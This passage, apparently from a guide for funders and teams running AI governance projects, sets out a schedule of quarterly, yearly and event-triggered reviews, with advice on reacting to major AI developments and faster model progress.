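| Every quarter | Compare test results and warning signs with their dates; reread the pre-mortem list; call the group most likely to do the same work; update the combined probability | Team lead | Staff numbers and the next test |
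| Every year | Check uptake, score predictions, hold a retrospective, bring in a new critic, and redo the route, the counterfactual estimate and the combined calculation from the beginning | Someone who didn't start the project | Continue, shrink, hand over or stop |
| Within a month of a major event | Redo the feedback table and recheck the assumptions and counterfactual estimates that the event affects | Funder and team lead | Only the parts of the plan that depend on them |

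A major event might be a much stronger model, a change of government, a serious incident or a rival's success. LintzA (2025) listed several that January in *The Game Board has been Flipped*, including a new American president, forecasts that powerful AI would arrive sooner, and the success of China's DeepSeek. LintzA argued that together they made many AI governance strategies obsolete. Some of these developments were connected, since better models also shorten forecasts, so a team shouldn't count each as a separate reason to change course. The team should name the assumption that an event has undermined, and if it can't find one, wait for the next quarterly review.

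If AI is now improving twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a team whose plan depends on the abilities of future models should run the yearly checks every six months. The funder should put the dates of these checks in the grant agreement, because a team in trouble will be tempted to postpone them.
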